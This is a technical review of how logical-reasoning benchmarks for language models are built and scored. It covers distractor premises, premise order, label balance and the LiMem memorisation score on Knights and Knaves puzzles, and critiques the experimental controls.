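Suppose a model gets 95% of problems right at nominal depth 1 and 60% at depth 5. The drop may come from the wording of general statements, from extra premises or from a tendency to answer Unknown when a problem looks long. To attribute the drop to the number of steps, researchers need problems that actually require those steps and are otherwise alike. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b comes close to this standard, and it shows that longer proofs themselves were harder for the model. It does not show that the model lacked an inference rule, because the errors examined by hand came from premises the model overlooked.

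Equal accuracy at every nominal depth of FLD×2 can also mislead, because the model may never have needed more than two or three steps. But it may still have worked through a longer proof, so a low count of mandatory steps doesn't prove that it took a shortcut.

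## Adding premises that do not matter

If a proof uses every premise in a problem, a model can often answer correctly without finding the proof. For example, a problem might have the premises "Alice is smart. If smart, then evil. If evil, then sad." and ask whether Alice is sad. The label is True, but because every adjective in the premises applies to Alice, a model could answer True just because "sad" appears there. Deleting the last rule would not reveal this shortcut. The label would change to Unknown under the open-world assumption, but the word "sad" would disappear too, so a model that only looks for the word would still answer correctly.

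Distractors can expose the trick, but only some of them do.

### Four premises to add to one problem

The table adds one premise at a time, first to the complete problem and then to the version without "If evil, then sad".

| Added premise | Kind | Label, complete problem | Label, last rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | True | Unknown |
| If famous, then kind. | Disjoint distractor | True | Unknown |
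| If smart, then famous. | Distractor that shares a term with the proof | True | Unknown |
| If smart and kind, then sad. | Near miss | True | Unknown |
| Alice is not evil. | Contradicting premise | "Sad" and "not sad" both follow | "Sad" and "not sad" both follow |

The disjoint distractor shares no adjective with the proof. It lengthens the text, but a model can skip it just by following the words that connect to "smart" and "sad". Looking for the word "sad" still works in both versions.

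"If smart, then famous" is harder to ignore because it applies to Alice but doesn't help the proof. The solver now has to choose between two rules that begin with "smart". PrOntoQA-OOD puts a distractor like this next to each step of the proof. A model that follows the wrong rule and stops there will answer Unknown, so this kind of distractor lowers accuracy most when the label is True.

The near miss would prove that Alice is sad if she were also kind, but that isn't among the premises. Once the last rule is removed, a model wrongly answers True if it matches the word "sad" in the near miss or ignores "and kind". In the complete problem, both mistakes would go unnoticed because True is the correct answer. Near misses are therefore most useful when the label isn't True. Juran and colleagues' generator can add both derivations that lead nowhere and near misses that lack a single premise.

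"Alice is not evil" contradicts the other premises, which prove that Alice is evil. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement (the principle of explosion), including both "Alice is sad" and "Alice is not sad". Adding this premise therefore changes what follows, so it is not a distractor. Researchers can still test how models handle contradictions, but they have to decide by convention which answer counts as right.

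*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a distractor as a new rule that shares terms with the premises and leaves the label of every possible conclusion unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strict. If the premises imply that Alice is smart, adding "If smart, then famous" can change the label of "Alice is famous" from Unknown to True. Rules meet the definition only if they already follow from the premises, because adding any other rule makes that rule itself provable. In a test, only the query's label needs to stay the same.

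### Training with distractors: FLD and FLD×2

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, introduced FLD, the forerunner of FLD×2. Its generator adds up to about 20 distractors to a problem and mixes three kinds:

- Logical distractors look like a real premise. For the rule "if A and B, then C", the generator might add "if not A and B, then C".
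- Linguistic distractors replace one word of a premise with another word of the same type, which often produces nonsense.
- Negative-tree distractors come from a separate, irrelevant proof. The generator adds only the premises of that proof, so a solver that starts from them reaches a useless conclusion.

Logical distractors can lead to wrong labels. FLD makes Unknown problems by deleting premises that the proof needs. Suppose the proof that Alice is famous uses "Alice is kind", "Alice is smart" and "if kind and smart, then famous", and the generator adds the distractor "if smart and not kind, then famous". If it then deleted "Alice is kind" and nothing checked the result, the problem would be labelled Unknown. The correct answer would still be True, because one of the two rules makes Alice famous whether or not she is kind.

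To measure what distractors contribute to training, the researchers trained one small T5 on 30,000 problems without distractors and another on 30,000 problems of the same type with distractors. They then gave each model 300 practice problems of the kind used in the test. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model got both the answer and the proof right.

| Training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
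|---|---|---|
| None on deduction, apart from the 300 practice problems | 38.9 | 31.0 |
| Without distractors | 76.4 | 56.7 |
| With distractors | 75.2 | 66.8 |

Training with distractors raised scores by 10 points on problems that had them and lowered scores by about 1 point on problems that didn't. The model trained without distractors still scored far above the untrained model on problems with distractors, so most of what it had learned carried over. It had presumably learned to apply inference rules but was worse at choosing premises. The same study found that GPT-4 sometimes included irrelevant premises in its proofs and seldom answered Unknown, even when the premises neither proved nor disproved the statement.

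For FLD×2, Morishita and colleagues changed the generator to make distractors by weakening real premises, because language models in early experiments had often concluded H from F and "if F and G, then H" without having established G. From "F and G" the generator makes the distractor "F", and from "if F, then H" it makes "if F and G, then H". As long as the original premise is still in the problem, the weakened copy can't change any label, because it already follows from the original. If the original is missing, a careless solver may draw a conclusion that the weaker copy doesn't support.

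They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of these problems and tested it on other logic benchmarks, where its average score rose from 42.8% to 52.2%. Training on problems without distractors raised it to 49.9%, so distractors account for about a quarter of the gain. It is less clear that weakened premises work better than the older distractors. Training on the original FLD raised the average to 51.6%, and the two sets of problems also differ in vocabulary, inference rules and wording.

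### Up to 20 distractors in QMFOL

QMFOL tests how well current models handle distractors without being trained to do so. Its problems are about properties of single things, such as whether a food is perishable or served hot. Each problem has a proof depth of 5 to 20 and 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors. The answers True, False and Unknown are equally common, and the premises appear in random order.

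The generator can make a distractor by copying a rule and replacing one property with a new one. For example, "if smart and kind, then sad" can become "if smart and tall, then sad", which is a near miss, or "if smart and kind, then tall", which has a conclusion the proof doesn't need. It can also write a new rule that connects an existing property to between one and four new ones.

An if-then rule with a new property can't prove anything about the old properties, because we can always choose which things have the new property so that the rule holds. But the generator also produces some distractors that begin with "there is", and these can add information about an old property. For example, "There is a food that is sour and crunchy" implies that something is sour, which could change a label. A language model turns each problem into English, a second step turns the English back into logic,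 and a theorem prover checks that the label is still right. Zheng and colleagues also inspected 50 problems by hand and found no errors.

There are 576 problems for each number of distractors. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
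| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

With 20 distractors, Gemini 3.1 Pro got five more problems wrong than with none, and GPT-5.4 at high effort got ten more wrong. Differences this small could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than 3 points with reasoning on, but more than 21 with reasoning off. DeepSeek could still solve the problems, but the distractors made this much harder without a long written search.

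Distractors also make the text longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Twenty of them add about 603 tokens on average, so Zheng and colleagues appended 600 tokens of text marked as unimportant to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B, the model that distractors had hurt most, scored 75.7% on these, compared with 76.7% on the original problems and 50.3% with 20 distractors. Length alone therefore explains very little of its drop in accuracy.

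This control is good but doesn't show what makes the distractors hard. A block of filler at the end is easy to recognise and leaves the real premises next to each other, whereas distractors are separate rules scattered among them. Twenty disjoint rules would have been a closer match and would have shown whether Qwen3-32B had trouble with rules that connect to the proof or with any large number of extra rules.

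Some answers also changed from wrong to right when distractors were added. GPT-5.4 at high effort failed one problem without distractors and solved the version with five. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking, but simpler explanations are possible. The researchers took only one answer per problem, at a setting where GPT-5.4 may answer differently each time. Each version also seems to have been translated into English separately, so the wording may differ as well as the number of rules. Changes from right to wrong were more common overall, and the averages are more reliable evidence than changes on single problems.

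### Filler, order and copies in 2-SAT

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of puzzle, called 2-SAT. Each clause joins two alternatives with "or", such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". The solver has to decide whether all the clauses can be true together and, if so, give an assignment that satisfies them. Each clause is equivalent to an if-then rule, because "either not A or B" means the same as "if A, then B". The clauses contradict each other exactly when, for some A, one chain of these rules leads from A to not-A and another leads from not-A back to A.

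The researchers built one family of contradictory puzzles and three families of solvable ones, then added filler clauses about people who appear nowhere else. Filler significantly reduced the accuracy of four reasoning models in all three solvable families. It had no significant effect in the contradictory family, but two of the models had scored below 2% on puzzles of that size even without filler, so their accuracy could hardly fall further.

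The families may differ because a solver can show that a puzzle is contradictory using only the clauses that clash, but to solve a satisfiable puzzle it has to assign everyone to a team, including the people in the filler. Filler in the solvable families therefore adds work, even though it doesn't affect whether the puzzle has a solution. This means it isn't a distractor in the same sense as an unused premise in a deduction problem.

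Filler clauses were still easier than some real ones. In the family built from pairs of people whose teams depend on each other, 20 real clauses plus 30 filler clauses were easier than 50 real clauses.

Changing the order of the clauses affected accuracy in every family, though it helped in the family with linked pairs. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that shuffling broke up a misleading pattern that neighbouring clauses had seemed to form. In another family, where a single clause connects two halves of the puzzle, the position of that clause made no significant difference. The models often rewrote the puzzle as an unordered list of constraints before trying to solve it.

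In a neater test, the researchers took a puzzle of 50 clauses and added a copy with new names, making 100 clauses. A solver that noticed the repetition could solve the first half and reuse the solution. These puzzles were about as hard for the models as puzzles with 100 different clauses, and the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. The models failed to save effort, but they may still have been able to apply each clause correctly, so the result isn't evidence that they lacked a rule.

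The benchmark also includes a safeguard against lucky answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly called 88.3% of the contradictory puzzles solvable, and this strong preference for one answer helped it score well on the solvable families. On the largest puzzles, with 200 clauses, it correctly answered "solvable" 98.3% of the time but never gave an assignment that worked.

### Premises in an inconvenient order

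Distractors separate premises that a proof uses together, so they can disrupt the order of the proof even if the original premises stay in sequence. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) varied premise order and the number of distractors independently. They generated SimpleLogic-style problems whose proofs need 4 to 12 rules, added 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules, and presented each problem in five orders.

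They measured order with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take every pair of rules and count how many pairs appear in the same order as in the proof (S) and how many appear the other way round (R):

τ = (S − R) / (S + R)

τ is 1 when the rules are in proof order and −1 when they are exactly reversed. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs of rules are in proof order. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs on problems that need 12 rules and have no distractors.

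| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from that order, while GPT-4-turbo did better with the order reversed than slightly shuffled. That makes some sense, because a solver can also work backwards from the query. In tests on GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L, adding distractors lowered accuracy further and made order matter more.

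The mistakes help explain why. The models tended to use rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5% of problems with the rules in proof order and in 30.0% with the rules reversed. Such a model can apply modus ponens when the right rule comes next, but doesn't reliably search for that rule when it appears elsewhere.

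Every query in this test is labelled True, which would normally be a serious flaw. But Chen and colleagues gave credit only for a completely valid proof, so a model that just answered True would score zero.

These results are now history. QMFOL shuffles all its premises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 98.8% of the problems with 20 distractors right.

### Does a perfect score at 128 steps mean anything?

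Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models, none of them among the largest, in three phases. In the first, the models had to decide whether the last symbol in a chain of up to 128 if-then rules with random symbols was true. The second phase kept the chain at four rules and added up to 128 disjoint distractors. The third used a chain of five rules, some distractors and a premise that contradicted the second step of the chain. The models could answer True, False or Indeterminate.

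Most models scored at or near 100% on the longest chains. Distractors lowered scores only moderately, but the contradiction made scores collapse. Islam and colleagues conclude that chain length is not the main difficulty for these models.

The correct answer is True for every problem in the first two phases and Indeterminate for every problem in the third. The table compares the results with those of a hypothetical model that always answers True. The figures are percentages at the greatest chain length or number of distractors tested for each model, except for the contradiction results, which combine all the problems each model received.

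| Model | Chains | Distractors | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers True | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 100 | 80–100 | 0–0.3 |
| Nine reasoning models | 70–100 | 65–100 | 7.5–72.5 |

The instruction-tuned models look almost exactly like the imaginary one. They were also limited to 128 output tokens, enough for an answer but not for a written proof of 128 steps. Open models with about 30 billion parameters could only guess when answering Vompa and Tammet's multi-step LP problems directly. Those problems are harder because they contain many irrelevant rules, but it is still hard to believe that models of this size or smaller followed 128 steps without writing them down. They could have answered more easily by checking whether the query was the conclusion of one of the rules, since every rule in a chain belongs to the proof.

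Llama-3.1-8B did not always answer True. It got 2 of 20 problems with 32 distractors wrong, so the extra rules had some effect on it. The reasoning models' results are more credible because they had room to work through the chain. But the researchers didn't analyse the written reasoning, so we can't tell how a model reached its answers, even when it scored perfectly.

Islam and colleagues partly address the problem. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that a preference for certain answers could explain the differences between the phases, and they call for tests with balanced labels. But they don't apply the same doubt to the chain results, which they still present as evidence that models can usually follow long chains. A fairer conclusion is that the first phase can reveal a failure but can't establish success. A simple remedy would be to delete one rule from the middle of half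 the chains. The correct label for those chains would then be Indeterminate, so a model that always answered True would score 50%.

QMFOL shows how much a model's accuracy can vary with the correct label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.0% of the True problems right, 74.6% of the Unknown ones and 67.5% of the False ones. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 77.1% of the True problems right but only 11.9% of the False ones, because it usually answered Unknown to those. A test with only True problems would have missed most of Claude Sonnet's errors.

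Scores in the contradiction phase are also hard to interpret. The premises imply that the last symbol is true, and in classical logic they also imply that it is false, so True is at least a defensible answer. "Indeterminate" is a reasonable convention too, since a person who noticed the contradiction might drop one premise to remove it, and whether the conclusion still followed would depend on which one. Islam and colleagues explain that the label is a convention of their benchmark and not a claim about every logic, but their prompt never told the models to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict. A score of 0% may therefore mean that a model didn't detect the contradiction, or that it did and still gave the answer the chain supports.

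### Controls for a distractor experiment

Added premises need a control of the same length and form. For every distractor that shares terms with the proof, another version of the problem can substitute a rule that has the same number of words but shares no terms with the proof. If accuracy is lower with the distractors that share terms, neither length nor the number of rules can explain the difference.

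Labels have to vary within each condition, not just across the whole test. If every problem with distractors were labelled True and every problem without them Unknown, a model's bias towards one answer would look like an effect of the distractors. Designers can vary the labels by deleting one necessary premise from half the problems and adding the same distractors to both halves. Near misses could then cause visible errors.

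A solver should check each problem again after the program adds the distractors. Random symbols can collide. In two of Islam and colleagues' contradiction problems, a rule meant to be disjoint shared a symbol with the chain. To catch accidental contradictions, the solver should test whether the query and its negation both follow. It should also recalculate the proof depth, because an added rule can create a shorter proof that gives the same label.

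Finally, the useful premises need to stay in comparable positions across versions. A program can keep them in the same relative order in every version and insert the distractors and the disjoint control rules at the same places. It can instead shuffle the premises, but one shuffle per problem does not separate the effect of order from the effect of the distractors. Several shuffles of each version would show how much accuracy varies with order alone.

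## Scoring consistency across versions of one problem

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model solves the same problems in both versions. If a model solves 70 of 100 puzzles and 70 of their changed versions, it may have solved both versions of all 70, or of as few as 40. In 2024, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* introduced a score that compares results for each puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned models on logic puzzles, made small changes to those puzzles and counted how many the models could no longer solve. They took a large loss as a sign of memorisation, which it often is, but a solver that memorises nothing can also get a high score.

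### Oliver and Jacob

One puzzle about truth-telling knights and lying knaves has two people, Oliver and Jacob. Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, or in other words, that they are the same type.

Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, they are different types and Jacob's statement is false, which is impossible for a knight. If Jacob is a knave, they are the same type and his statement is true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver must be a knight, which means his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

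The puzzles have two to eight people, whose statements can combine simple claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A program tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps a puzzle only if exactly one combination fits the statements. A model must identify everyone correctly, so guessing would solve 1 in 4 of the two-person puzzles and 1 in 256 of the eight-person ones.

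The researchers made six changed versions of each puzzle:

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New statement | Oliver says "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight" | Both are knights |
| New leaf (one elementary claim) | Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight" | Both are knights |
| New personal names | Oliver and Jacob become Caspian and Osiris | Same roles |
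| New role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Oliver is a saint, Jacob a sinner |
| New order | Jacob's statement comes first | Same |
| Flipped roles | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie | Oliver is a knave, Jacob a knight |

The first two change the logic, and the program looks for a version with a single solution that differs from the old one. This check is necessary because a changed puzzle can have more than one solution. In an illustration in the 2025 version of the paper, Jacob instead says that Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight. Oliver must then be a knave, but Jacob could be a knight or a knave, so the puzzle has two solutions.

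### The LiMem score

The researchers call their score LiMem, for "local inconsistency-based memorization":

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

Accuracy is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 54 of those 90 when one person makes a new statement. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 54/90 = 0.6. Its LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, the share of the 100 puzzles that it solved only in their original form.

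A model that solves almost nothing also gets a low score, so a low LiMem is a good sign only when accuracy is high.

### Memorisation and generalisation rose together

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, separately on each puzzle size. They used 1,000 training puzzles per size, except for two-person puzzles, where they used 200. They trained some models on the answers alone and others on worked solutions too. Training accuracy was close to 100% on puzzles with three or five people. On eight-person training puzzles, LiMem reached about 0.5, meaning the models solved about half of these puzzles only in the form they had practised. New statements and leaves usually hurt performance more than new names or a new order.

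Training on puzzles of one size usually improved the models' accuracy on other sizes. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, it solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from about 1% before training. It also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Memorised answers wouldn't help with unseen puzzles, and guessing can't explain these results either, so GPT-4o-mini must have learned something that applies to new puzzles. However, all the puzzles came from the same generator, and the researchers ask whether the model had picked up shortcuts that work on only some puzzles.

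As training went on, LiMem, accuracy on unseen puzzles and consistency all rose. LiMem can rise while consistency improves because it multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after a change. Suppose a model solves 30% of its training puzzles early on and fails 80% of those after a change. Its LiMem is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it later solves 95% and fails only half of those after a change, its LiMem is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The score almost doubles, although the model solves far more changed puzzles than before. The 2025 version of the paper reports similar results for Zebra puzzles.

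### Learning from wrong answers

The researchers also trained models on answers that were all wrong. For a puzzle with N people, they picked a random number from 1 to N and reversed that many people's roles. Llama3-8B still got better at unseen puzzles. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when trained on five-person puzzles with all wrong answers, but it did when at most half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers suggest that Llama learned from the roles that were still correct. However, the procedure reverses three of five roles on average, so any single role is wrong 60% of the time. Llama could have learned from whether two people are of the same type, which is still correct 60% of the time because reversing both roles leaves the relation unchanged.

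Llama may also have learned how to present an answer. Before training, it solved only 2% of five-person puzzles, slightly below chance, so it may often have failed to assign everyone a role. But learning the format can't easily explain the whole gain, because Llama also improved when the prompt included a solved example that showed the format.

GPT-4o-mini improved even when every worked solution it trained on contained a wrong step or had its steps shuffled, though it improved more with correct ones.

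### Looking inside the model

The researchers tested whether models trained on answers alone had learned to tell true claims from false ones. They gave Llama3-8B 200 correct and 200 incorrect conclusions, each with its puzzle, and trained a simple classifier (a probe) on each layer's output to separate the two groups. The probes were almost perfectly accurate around the 14th and 15th layers. For puzzles with more people, accuracy passed 85% at a later layer.

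The near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence because the researchers measured it on the same 400 examples they had used to fit the probe. Each layer of Llama3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers per example, which is usually enough for a linear classifier to separate 400 examples even if their labels are random. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is better evidence. Probes on that earlier model usually stayed below 90%, so fine-tuning had made true and false claims easier to tell apart. The comparison does not show whether the model used this information to answer.

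The researchers then labelled each solved training puzzle "reasoning" if the model also solved the changed version and "memorisation" if it didn't. They used classifiers to predict the label and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random puzzle from one group above a random puzzle from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Features of the text, such as its length, gave at most 0.63 for models trained on answers alone and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions. Llama's internal activations gave 0.70. But the classifiers may have been predicting difficulty, because longer puzzles tend to be harder, and a model is more likely to fail a changed version of a hard puzzle whether or not it memorised the original.

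### The score of a solver with no memory

Suppose a solver has memorised nothing and gets each puzzle right independently with probability p. It solves the original with probability p and fails the changed version with probability 1 − p, so its expected LiMem is p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

If a puzzle counts as consistently solved only when the solver gets k changed versions right, the expected score is p(1 − pᵏ):

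| Accuracy p | 1 changed version | 2 versions | 3 versions | 6 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A solver that is right 90% of the time would score 0.42 with six versions, although it has memorised nothing. Scores from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

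With one changed version, p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. The scores of about 0.5 on eight-person puzzles are well above that, so this kind of error can't explain them. A score of 0.2 alone would not be evidence of memorisation.

Real models don't have the same chance of success on every problem, so the score expected from repetition is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the individual problems, which is lower than p(1 − p). *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding model on each of 128 tasks. The model never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Overall, 19.5% of the runs succeeded, so p(1 − p) gives an expected score of 0.16 from repeating the same tasks, but the measured variation within tasks implies only about 0.05. (The reported standard deviation is 5.2 successes in 512 runs, and 5.2²/512 ≈ 0.05.)

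### Rerunning the same puzzle

Researchers can measure this random variation by giving the model the unchanged puzzle again. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared answers to four paraphrases of a question with answers to four word-for-word repeats. The repeats produced much less inconsistency, especially at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. *DynaMath* (2024), a visual maths test, also reports how consistently models answer a repeated question.

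The baseline has to track individual answers, because total scores can stay the same while answers change. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs, but that range does not show how many questions got different answers. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asked each question ten times and required the same choice at least nine times before calling a model consistent.

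However, a rerun can't detect every false sign of memorisation. The Knights and Knaves researchers tested their models at temperature zero, so repeating a puzzle should nearly always give the same answer and a score close to 0. But changing a statement creates a different puzzle, which a model may fail even without randomness or memorisation. If a model can solve 70% of all such puzzles, and success on one barely predicts success on its altered version, LiMem is again about 0.21.

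### Comparing with unseen puzzles

Researchers can address this problem by also calculating the score for puzzles the model never trained on. The model can't recall the answers to these, so any inconsistency must have another cause. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* includes this comparison. Among the puzzles they solved, the fine-tuned models were generally more consistent on unseen puzzles than on training puzzles when there were five or eight people, but there was little difference with three. This comparison is better evidence of memorisation than the training scores alone.

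LiMem counts puzzles that the model solves only in the original version, but it also helps to count those it solves only in the changed version. As shares of all puzzles, the first minus the second equals the drop in accuracy. For the solver with p = 0.7, both shares are 0.21, so the difference is 0. A model that relied on stored answers would lose many more puzzles than it gained.

Accuracy may also drop because the changed puzzles are harder. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) divides Knights and Knaves puzzles of the same size into easy and hard ones according to how their statements use "if" and "if and only if". In one of its easy puzzles, Eurydice says "Victoria is a knight and Victoria is a knave". Nobody can be both, so Eurydice must be a knave. Victoria says that Eurydice is not a knave, so Victoria is lying too. Replacing Eurydice's statement would remove this easy start. The Knights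 and Knaves generator creates new statements within the same size limits, which keeps difficulty only roughly constant. It also produces a step-by-step solution for every puzzle, so designers could keep only the changed versions whose solutions are about as long as the original's.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a third version of each puzzle to control for difficulty. The researchers turned famous puzzles into easy questions that still resembled the originals, then put each easy question into a new setting. All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points on a set of 64 problems. Some models could therefore solve easy questions that they got wrong in the familiar wording. Even reasoning models gave the solution to the original puzzle about a fifth of the time.

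Counting such answers would work for Knights and Knaves too. An eight-person puzzle has 255 wrong answers, so a model that often gives the old answer to the changed puzzle is probably recalling it. But some old answers differ from the new one by a single role, and a careless solver could reach those by chance.

### Memorisation that the score misses

LiMem can also be too low. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of its training puzzles, and can solve any other puzzle, including the changed versions, with probability r. Assuming its errors are independent,

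LiMem = [m + (1 − m)r] × (1 − r)

If r is 0.2, a model that has memorised no answers scores 0.16 and one that has memorised all of them scores 0.80. If r is 0.9, the scores are 0.09 and 0.10. Once a model reasons well, the score hardly depends on how much it has memorised, because the model can work out the changed puzzles. LiMem therefore comes closer to measuring memorised answers that the model can't work out.

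*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image recognition, defines memorisation differently. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability when that example is left out. This requires no changed version of the example, but it does require retraining the model, so the researchers scored only the hardest 5% of their training examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this definition measures generalisation, since the score depends on whether the model can get an example right without having seen it. The paper instead measures how well a network can learn randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise. By that measure, less memorisation did not directly correspond to better generalisation.

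### Flipping knights and knaves

In the version with flipped roles, accuracy fell to almost zero and Llama3-8B's LiMem on training puzzles reached about 0.8. These are the same result, because if the model solves no changed puzzles, the consistency ratio is 0 and LiMem equals its accuracy on the originals. The 0.8 therefore means that Llama solved about 80% of the original puzzles, and it does not indicate how.

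Llama could have failed the flipped puzzles in several ways. In the flipped version of the example, Oliver says that he is a knave and Jacob is a knight, which is the correct answer. A model would get both roles wrong if it recalled the old answer, or if it correctly worked out that Oliver tells the truth but then used the usual definition and called him a knight. A model that kept the usual definitions throughout would find no solution, because an Oliver who tells the truth can't say he is a knave, and if he lies, Jacob's statement leads to a contradiction.

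The new definition also conflicts with what "knight" normally suggests, much as "all mammals are cats" conflicts with common knowledge. The researchers suspect a bias towards seeing knights as truthful. They describe this change as somewhat adversarial and keep it mainly for reference. The saint-and-sinner version, which replaces the same words without reversing their associations, reduced performance much less. To separate recall from confusion about the words, researchers could look at flipped versions of puzzles the model solved without having trained on them. If it fails these as often as flipped versions of its training puzzles, recalled answers can't be the main cause of the failures.

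### Later uses of the score

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used LiMem to compare two ways of training a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The other was fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution from several the model wrote for each puzzle. Fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy on unseen puzzles, while LiMem rose quickly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, and LiMem rose little or even fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model memorises when fine-tuned on solutions and generalises when trained with reinforcement learning.

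Part of this contrast could come from the formula. A solver with no memory has an expected score of p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. This score rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average accuracy from 19% to 89%, which would lower the expected score from 0.15 to 0.10. A method that raised accuracy from 19% to 40% would increase it to 0.24. The higher accuracy on unseen puzzles is good evidence that reinforcement learning worked better here, but the LiMem curves add less evidence than they seem to. Fine-tuning also does more than memorise, since GPT-4o-mini reached 52% on unseen eight-person puzzles after fine-tuning.

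Other researchers also treat inconsistency as a sign of memorisation. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) changed the numbers in science and engineering tasks by about 15% and asked models whether they could do the tasks. It treats changed verdicts as strong evidence of memorisation, but this inference again needs a rerun baseline. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) instead hypothesises that small edits make completions of memorised text collapse suddenly, while completions of other text get worse gradually. In its example, GPT-4o's completions declined abruptly for a Shakespeare poem and slowly for a recent BBC article.

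Golsefid also makes the changes larger in steps, and records the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its starting value. This works better than LiMem for an unreliable solver. If a model gets 70% of the problems right at every level, it never falls below the 56% threshold, even if it solves different problems each time. But the threshold shows only where accuracy drops, and memorisation is one of several possible causes.

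*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) goes further, stating that Knights and Knaves puzzles let researchers clearly separate reasoning from memorisation because each has a single, certain solution. This makes answers easy to mark, but it doesn't show whether a model worked out the solution or recalled it.

### Reasoning beneath a memorised answer

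Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined how a network can hold both a rule and memorised exceptions to it. They trained small Transformers on sums of two four-digit numbers, where 5% of the sums had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After training, the networks answered new sums correctly and reproduced the memorised wrong answers.

After 4,000 training steps, the networks gave the correct answers to nearly all of the false sums, although they had never been shown those answers. They began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps, and even then they continued to add. When the researchers tried to read the first digit of the answer to a false sum from an intermediate layer, they found the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. The memorised digit became dominant in the last layer.

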